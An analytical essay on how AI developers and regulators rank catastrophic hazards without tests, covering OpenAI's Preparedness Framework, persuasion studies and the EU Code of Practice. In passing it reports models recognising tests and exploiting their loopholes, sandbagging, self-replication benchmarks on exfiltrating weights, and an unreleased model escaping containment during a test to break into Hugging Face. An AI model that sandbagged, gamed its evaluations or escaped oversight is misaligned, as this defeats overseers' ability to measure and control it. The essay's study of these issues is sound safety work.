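# Ranking AI hazards before there are tests for them

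## Why severity estimates and evaluations depend on each other

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and a few governments have begun to turn parts of this practice into law. Nobody can test for everything at once, so someone has to decide which dangers come first. Starting with the worst is natural but difficult, because how bad a danger is depends partly on what AI models can do, and often nobody knows that until a test exists. Companies and regulators have had to rank dangers anyway, by asking experts, reasoning through how an attack would go, forecasting what models will soon be able to do, and in one case requiring that a danger be measurable.

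Suppose a model might be able to help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. That ability is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm. Its *severity* is how much harm follows if someone uses the model this way, and its *likelihood* is the chance of that happening within a given period. Severity times likelihood gives *expected harm*. A severity figure needs a stated scale because some authors count deaths or dollars and others use a rating.

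A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of who could cause the harm, how, and what the AI contributes. In the example, a lone novice picks a pathogen, gets hold of materials, fails at the laboratory work for lack of practice, and gets past the failure with the model's advice. A *capability evaluation*, or "test", examines what a model can do. It might be multiple-choice questions on laboratory technique, or a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with other tools. Here it is the difference in performance between novices who have the model and novices who have only the internet. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives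 as a typical threshold the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The circular argument

Put as an explicit argument, the difficulty runs as follows.

1. Good tests are costly, so some hazards must come before others.
2. The order should follow expected harm.
3. Expected harm depends on what models can do and on how far that helps someone cause harm.
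4. Only tests show what models can do and how far it helps.
5. Therefore the order in which to build the tests depends on the results of those tests.

The conclusion does seem to follow, so anyone who wants to escape it has to deny or weaken a premise.

Some evaluations take far more time and money than others. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can compare a new model's scores with an older model's on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) in days. Testing for a particular skill that experts consider the bottleneck for an attacker takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a large part of an attack with human participants takes so many resources that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year,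 and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Automated tests can also be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a cost of about $40,000 for running nine models through nine benchmarks.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks give better evidence than reasoning from first principles, cost far less than laboratory trials, and can help to rule capabilities out. But they can help to rule a capability out only while models score badly, and METR reports that models now outscore human experts on most biology benchmarks. Many benchmarks also reach *saturation*, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart.

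Even the cheap tests do not exist for every hazard. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted questions from existing benchmarks by the capabilities named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and none on automated AI research. Another 9,502, or 81% of all the capability questions, tested the ability to process several kinds of media, so expected harm did not guide the people who wrote those benchmarks.

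Few people openly dispute that hazards should be ranked by expected harm, but OpenAI requires a tracked hazard to be measurable, so ease of measurement also affects the ranking.

The next premise is that expected harm has two unknowns, and it matters because people often confuse them. A high virology score describes a model's ability, but how much danger that ability creates depends on who has the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI may add rungs. A state programme with laboratories and trained staff is already near the top of the ladder. A novice is far below, and good advice does not supply the missing materials. The paper cautions that the gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

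The argument depends mostly on the premise that only tests can fill in these unknowns. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that abilities emerge in training rather than being installed one by one, and that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described predicting a model's abilities before training as "a fun guessing game".

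Evaluations also depend on severity estimates, because nobody can design a test without some prior view of which harms matter. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform. The designer then settles the threat model, derives the critical capabilities from it, sets a threshold, and only then writes tasks. In the paper's worked example, a decision-maker worries about software developers attacking the power plants or other infrastructure where they work. The critical skill is moving unnoticed from one machine to the next inside a network. Skill at scouting a target from outside is left out because an employee already knows the place, but it might well have been included if the worry were outsiders. The earlier judgement about harm therefore determines the test's content as well as its priority.

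### Three ways to rank without a test

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting judgements of probability or severity from experts. It can supply estimates where no tests exist. For example, a virologist knows how often beginners fail at lab work, which helps estimate the expected harm of the novice case even if no one has tested a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts.

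The experts' answers may rest mostly on published scores, in which case the procedure only restates old test results, or on very little evidence, in which case even a careful procedure only averages guesses. The Frontier Model Forum suggests surveying experts and forecasters to estimate how a capability already demonstrated changes the probability of harm. That is a sensible use of experts, but they have to be consulted before the test to end the circular dependence between severity estimates and evaluations.

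*Threat-model reasoning* means ranking hazards by working out who would attack, which step would stop them, and whether an AI could plausibly get them past it. It partly removes the need for tests, because an analyst can use the attacker's situation and history to work out how far an ability *would* help before any model has it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a coding model, includes an example. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm, found that all of them had required the same three skills, and used those skills to choose its tests. The analyst still can't learn from this reasoning whether a given model has the skills.

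The reasoning can also leave things out. Barnett and Thiergart note that it has to cover every route to harm. They think this may be achievable for human attackers, because domain experts can try to out-think them, but an AI acting on its own might notice routes that no human would. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may pick the wrong bottleneck. For example, if experts decide that inventing a new agent is the hard part of a biological attack, a model that fails to invent one may still help in ways nobody tested.

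Outsiders also often cannot see how companies decide which risks to prioritise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and gave Google's 10% for its prioritisation of severe and probable risks. Google had said it chose domains where, "based on early research", severe risks seemed most likely to arise, but it had not listed the scenarios it considered or explained why the chosen ones were the worst.

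*Capability forecasting* predicts when models will be able to do something. It challenges the other half of the premise, that only testing a model can show what it can do. If scores have risen steadily for three years, a developer can infer something about next year's model before having it to test. The usual approach looks for precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In the novice case, a precursor might be the ability to answer textbook questions about laboratory technique.

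According to Barnett and Thiergart, forecasting a dangerous ability from a precursor works only if the precursor really comes first, the gap before the dangerous ability is long enough for someone to notice, and the forecasts are accurate. In 2024 they found no track record of accurate forecasts. A forecast also normally extends a series of past scores, so it needs at least a crude test to exist already. A hazard that nobody has ever measured has no such series. Forecasting therefore seems better suited to predicting when a known hazard will become serious than to finding out which of several unmeasured hazards is worst.

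### Installing safeguards without waiting

A company can also question why protection should wait for a ranking and a test, without disputing the premises. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. In 2025, several developers chose to act early.

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need because the model had clearly outscored its predecessor on the key tests. It kept the option of removing the protections if later testing showed that the model did not need them. OpenAI took the same approach to biological risk with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online,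 although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cyberattack capability with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The case for introducing safeguards early is partly practical. METR distinguishes between when a company must have a safeguard working and when it must start building one. Filters that block weapons-related answers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after a bad trial result will be late. Early use also gives developers time to reduce false alarms, in which the model refuses a legitimate scientific question.

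Precaution still requires ranking hazards. Anthropic's new deployment measures deliberately covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so someone had already ranked those hazards highest. For both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, precautions were triggered by test scores that had become too high to be reassuring. A hazard that no one has written a test for cannot trigger precautions in this way.

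### Ranking hazards and ranking tests

The worst hazard should not necessarily get the first test, as an invented example shows. Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of being real and would do harm of 100, while hazard B has a 50% chance of being real and would do harm of 1,000. Each needs its own safeguard, which costs 5, in the same units as harm, and works fully. A perfect test would reveal whether the hazard is real.

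The expected harm of hazard A is 0.10 × 100 = 10, and that of hazard B is 0.50 × 1,000 = 500, which is 50 times as large.

The value of a test is the expected cost of the best decision without it minus the expected cost of the best decision with it. Without a test, leaving A alone costs 10 on average and the safeguard costs 5, so a sensible company installs the safeguard. With the test, the company pays 5 only in the 10% of cases where A proves real, so its expected cost is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The test for A is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

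For B, doing nothing would cost 500, so the company again installs the safeguard and pays 5. With the test it pays 0.50 × 5 = 2.5, so the test is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A's test comes first, even though B is fifty times worse as a hazard. On these numbers both hazards justify the safeguard without a test, so a test can only save the company from paying for a safeguard it doesn't need. The safeguard is unnecessary 90% of the time for A but only 50% of the time for B.

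Now suppose the 10% estimate was wrong and A has a 2% chance of being real. Without a test, the company should leave A alone, because the expected cost of doing so is 0.02 × 100 = 2, less than the safeguard's cost of 5. With the test, the expected cost is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The test is therefore worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and B's test now ranks first.

| | Chance of being real | Harm if real | Expected harm | Best cost without a test | Cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
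|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A, first guess | 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 (install) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hazard B | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 5 (install) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hazard A, corrected | 2% | 100 | 2 | 2 (do nothing) | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The order of the tests flips when A's chance of being real is about 2.6%, since 0.026 × (100 − 5) is roughly 2.5. To choose between the tests, the company has to know whether A's chance is above or below 2.6%, but it wanted a test in order to estimate that chance. The ranking of the hazards is much less sensitive to A's chance. B stays ahead at either value for A, and would stay ahead by 500 to 100 even if A were certain. A rough method may therefore be good enough to identify the worst hazard but not to choose which test to build.

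The same arithmetic gives some support to installing safeguards without waiting for a test. Even a perfect test can't be worth more than the cost of the safeguard it might make unnecessary, because a company with no test can always pay 5 for the safeguard. If the test costs 6, nobody should buy it for this one decision. In practice, testing can be worth more than this example suggests, because a safeguard may also block legitimate research and one test result can inform decisions about several models.

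### What current tests can and cannot rule out

No real test is perfect in the sense of the example, and in the worst cases nobody could run a perfect one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers cannot let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with an AI's help. They can only test a related ability, such as whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Developers allow for this gap with a safety buffer, choosing a pass mark that a model should reach some months, or some amount of computing power, before it reaches the threshold itself.

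These stand-in tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti's view that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to guide a novice through making a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, but OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for the capability, so it could not say whether the model had it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has asked for tests that can "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong enough score would itself be good evidence of danger.

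Evaluations can rule out a hazard only under certain conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety arguments often rely on: that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it, and that evaluators will see warning signs before the dangerous capability arrives. By Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning, a low score on laboratory questions clears a model in the novice case only if the novice could not succeed without that knowledge and the testers got the model to do its best. The safest inference is from a comparison with a model already judged safe, and the Frontier Model Forum would accept a new model as safe if it is weaker across the board than that one. But this comparison does not help with the most capable models, which are the ones that raise the question.

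*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that testing is not yet good enough to establish that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or will not behave in a particular harmful way. It adds that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A low score is therefore weaker grounds for ranking a hazard lower than it was when models could not tell they were being tested.

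## OpenAI's rule that a tracked hazard must be measurable

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a written policy that lists the hazards for which OpenAI tests its most capable models, and the safeguards it requires once a model becomes too capable. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version in December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it in April 2025 and introduced five criteria, including measurability, for deciding which hazards belong on the list.

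### From four tracked categories to three

The beta covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to replicate itself and do AI research. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that rating was high or below.

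OpenAI chose the four hazards through loose threat modeling, looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It admitted that its risk levels were speculative and that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and it promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. A hazard did not need a good test to get on the list, because OpenAI expected to build and improve the tests later.

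Under version 2, a capability becomes a *Tracked Category* only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model in this area ends in severe harm.
4. *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
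5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A footnote to the beta version of its Preparedness Framework had set a similar threshold for catastrophe.

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model, tests every major release, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Hazards that could do severe harm but fail one of the criteria can become *Research Categories*, which have no such thresholds. The criteria are not weighted against each other, so even extreme severity cannot make up for a hazard that can't be measured.

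| Hazard | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, together with nuclear | Tracked | Meets the five criteria |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Meets the five criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked separately | A distinct, new and possibly irremediable risk, with its own tests |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research Category | Threat model not yet mature |
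| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with biological and chemical | Research Category | Large physical barriers; full study needs classified information |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria |

Many AI risks fall outside the three Tracked Categories. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared version 2 with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that researchers at MIT had compiled from the literature. They found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them. This count is a weaker criticism than it sounds, since the 24 include environmental harm and unequal performance across social groups, which OpenAI never meant this policy to cover. A stronger criticism is that, even among weapons, OpenAI did not ask for tests of whether a model could help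 with high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons.

### What the measurability criterion does

Measurability is an odd basis for a ranking because, unlike the other four criteria, it concerns the state of the tests rather than the hazard itself. In the previous section's invented example, hazard B had fifty times the expected harm of hazard A. If OpenAI could build a test for A but not for B, it would track A and leave B in research, however much worse B was.

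How serious this objection is depends on how one reads the criterion. Taken literally, it requires only that OpenAI *can* construct a test, so a hazard with no test today could still qualify, and the rule would exclude only hazards for which no test can be built. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". That condition is much stricter, and it comes close to ranking hazards by whether a test for them already exists.

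There is a decent argument for requiring that a tracked hazard be measurable. OpenAI promises not to release a model above the High threshold without safeguards, and the promise means little if nobody can tell whether a model is above it. If a company set a threshold for a hazard it couldn't measure, it would have to guess which models crossed it or treat every model as dangerous. This seems to me a good reason not to set a threshold for such a hazard, but it doesn't show that the hazard is less serious.

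The same list also determines which hazards OpenAI watches most closely, so a hazard that cannot have a threshold loses priority too.

OpenAI addresses hazards that lack tests through its Research Categories. The five categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For each, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, investing in rigorous tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. If OpenAI does this, the lack of a test only means that research comes first and a threshold later, which is roughly what someone worried about unmeasured hazards should want.

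Some Research Categories also have more immediate consequences. To address long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) whenever a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), OpenAI may assume a cautious upper bound on its ability instead of relying on its score.

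The Canadian company Cohere is stricter than OpenAI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the organisation SaferAI, Cohere rejects nuclear risks and self-replication outright on the grounds that studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature. The reviewers criticise Cohere for not explaining what would change its mind. A hazard in OpenAI's Research Categories can at least return to the main list. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the research, and its own Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews whether the evidence is sufficient. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without it.

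### Nuclear weapons and self-replication after the move

OpenAI's case for moving nuclear capability mixes an argument about likelihood with one about measurement. Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. That would justify a lower rank even if perfect tests existed, and the beta had already noted that the material requirements for biological and chemical weapons are less demanding. The expertise is also largely secret, so OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Secrecy makes the hazard harder to measure without making it smaller. A model might become useful to a government that already had the material, and a company limited to public information might not find out.

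Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the passage on secrecy and materials almost word for word, along with the promise to develop nuclear threat models. It also divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability into three tiers, and the upper two mention biological and chemical threats but not nuclear ones. OpenAI does test whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons, but these tests don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal.

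It is hard to say whether nuclear capability deserved its lower rank, because a test result is one of the main kinds of evidence that could have shown the rank was wrong.

The beta gave its highest rating, critical, to a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Version 2 split model autonomy into parts. AI self-improvement stayed a Tracked Category, but autonomous replication moved to research because OpenAI considered its threat model too immature for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. OpenAI also narrowed the definition to replication that causes severe harm without drawing on any ability the company tracks elsewhere, such as cyberattack. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but a model that escapes and supports itself would probably need some hacking skill, so the narrower definition may leave out the most likely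 cases.

Researchers outside the company did publish tests for parts of the ability. In the same month as version 2, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute released *RepliBench*, which divides replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a secure system, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. It contains 20 families of tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of them. It still struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

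So in April 2025 the parts of replication could be measured separately, but OpenAI had no agreed account of how they add up to severe harm. A test must closely track that harm to meet the measurability criterion. By May 2026, OpenAI had written three tiers for loss of control, the last of which includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". It called these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, so since the move to research it had produced a description but not a settled threshold.

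### Choosing first and modelling afterwards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the more basic objection that OpenAI's threat models are "post-hoc", meaning that the company decides what to track and then works out how the harm would come about. If so, the threat models cannot be the reason for the ranking. They would set thresholds within categories that OpenAI had picked on other grounds.

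The wording of version 2 partly supports this reading, because OpenAI commits to developing a threat model "for each Tracked Category", which implies that the category already exists. But the criteria for plausibility and severity require a causal path and a plausible threat model before a capability can qualify, so OpenAI must do some threat modelling first if it follows its own rule. Most likely, OpenAI uses a rough threat model to decide whether to list a hazard and develops a detailed one later. Outsiders cannot check the rough one, because OpenAI has published the criteria without explaining how each excluded category fails them.

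The same review scored OpenAI highest of twelve companies for identifying risks, but at only 32%. The score would have been higher if OpenAI had kept the beta's emphasis on unknown unknowns. Searching for unknown unknowns matters more under version 2 than under the beta, because a hazard that nobody has identified has neither a threat model nor a test, and so cannot meet the criteria.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

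Persuasion is the only category that OpenAI removed altogether, and measurability does not seem to have been the main reason. The beta had a full scale for it. A model was rated low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high-rated model had the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

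OpenAI also used the scale. Coggins and colleagues note that the company rated its o1 model medium for persuasion and released it, which the beta allowed.

In 2025 OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. First, many of the challenges of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of content. Second, the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and continued study of how models persuade and form relationships with users.

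The need for society-wide solutions is a weak reason to exclude a hazard, because a hazard can need both public measures and a test before a model's release. OpenAI tracks biological capability even though defences against pandemics also lie mostly outside an AI company's control.

The argument from severity is better, but OpenAI does not spell it out. Persuasion arguably meets the net-new criterion, which covers outcomes that were previously impossible at a given cost, because the worry in the beta was that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost. It fits the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable less well, because opinions usually shift slowly and people can argue back, although a country cannot easily rerun an election. The greatest obstacle is the severity scale, which counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so a manipulated election that killed nobody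 and left the economy intact would score nothing. The beta's bar for catastrophe was about as high, so OpenAI seems to have changed its view of what persuasion could lead to, but it has not published its reasoning.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies Google DeepMind as the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four domains its reviewers suggest: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

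The two companies may largely agree on the facts. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining severe harm. Leaving the term undefined allows a company to include damage to elections, which a definition limited to casualties and dollars would probably exclude.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Large experiments published in 2025 give a fairly good idea of how well models persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. People had a short text conversation with one of 19 models, which tried to change their views on one of 707 political issues, and then rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people no model had tried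 to persuade.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

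Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 people to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

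These are large effects for a short conversation, especially in American presidential politics, where most people have made up their minds. The models would probably rate medium or above on the beta's scale, since they did at least as well as ordinary campaign material. They are far below the critical level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

The experiments measure the persuasive effect of a conversation well, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that effect could lead to severe harm. Researchers recruited the participants for a conversation, and the participants reported their attitudes shortly afterward. For persuasion to cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, a great many people would have to talk to a model that someone had set up to persuade them, and outside an experiment most people can simply close the window. They would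 also have to act on their new opinion, and the action would have to be lethal or ruinously expensive.

The results therefore do not refute OpenAI's decision when judged by OpenAI's own scale. They show that the ability to persuade is among the easier dangerous capabilities to measure, because researchers can test it on thousands of volunteers, which they could not do with help in making a biological weapon. If persuasion fails the measurability criterion at all, it is because these tests do not closely track severe harm. The kind of threat modelling that Research Categories exist to support would address that problem, but OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category.

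Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in 2026, after the European Union had listed it among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers it under a much lower bar for harm, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI sets out no tiers for manipulation, so there is no threshold that could hold up a release. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do together and may not show up in a test of a single model.

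### The framework since August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It also cites an incident in which an unreleased model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

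The Hugging Face incident bears on the ranking of 2025. In version 2, OpenAI had warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that contain it, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. This was a good threat model, but long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That error left a known hazard without a safeguard. One incident cannot show that long-range autonomy should have been a Tracked Category, but it suggests that the danger was closer than its place in the framework implied.

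OpenAI responded with monitoring that samples every token (the small pieces of text a model processes) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. This kind of monitoring depends less on a ranking of hazards, because it can catch worrying behaviour that nobody had listed. OpenAI still has to decide which models are capable enough to need it.

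It was also unclear from outside who was applying the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI kept using the old thresholds during the rewrite. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical for cyberattack under the existing framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organized by the stages of a model's life instead of a list of hazards. It covers containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use inside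 the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

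## The European Union's list of four risks, and narrower lists elsewhere

OpenAI can change its own list of hazards at any time, but it is now also subject to lists written by governments, of which the European Union's is the most detailed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, offers one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs must assess four named risks and follow a set procedure for finding others.

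The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they assumed the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the result the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
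- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

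The definitions for weapons and cyberattack cover models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do, so they include help for a novice as well as help for a state programme. The drafters also kept nuclear weapons on the list, three months after OpenAI had moved them to its Research Categories.

The drafters justified all four risks in a single sentence. It said that they had considered the types, nature and sources of systemic risk, and had taken "international approaches" into account, as the AI Act required. They did not estimate the probability or harm of any of the four, or say which other candidates fell short. The choice therefore seems to rest on threat-model reasoning and on agreement with other bodies. That agreement is weak evidence if the bodies copied their lists from one another, and the drafters did not identify the international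 approaches they had relied on.

OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it can be measured. The European Commission's text puts the hazard on the list first, and the company must then define measurable tiers of risk for it, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present ability. The company must use tiers for the four listed risks, but if it finds a further risk that tiers do not suit, it may use other criteria to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

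During drafting, the list moved from the body of the Code to an appendix. The first draft had a separate section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks", and the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which measure how well a company carries out its commitments, and tightened the reporting duties instead. As a result, regulators can more easily check whether a company described its search for risks than whether it searched well.

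One disputable choice in the EU's list is how it treats automated AI research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both treat it as a domain of its own, but the EU lists it only as one source of risk and one route to loss of control. That placement fits the worry that models will escape supervision better than the worry that automated research would speed up every other dangerous capability while people remained in charge.

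### How a company looks for further risks

The procedure for finding other systemic risks has three steps.

1. **Compile candidates.** The company starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power, and sexual images of people who did not consent. It must also consider general evidence such as forecasts and incident databases, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office or the Office's scientific panel.
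2. **Analyse each candidate.** A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six further characteristics count in favour, among them speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The company also looks at sources of risk, which include 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies, such as power-seeking.
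3. **Decide which candidates are systemic.** The company makes this judgement itself.

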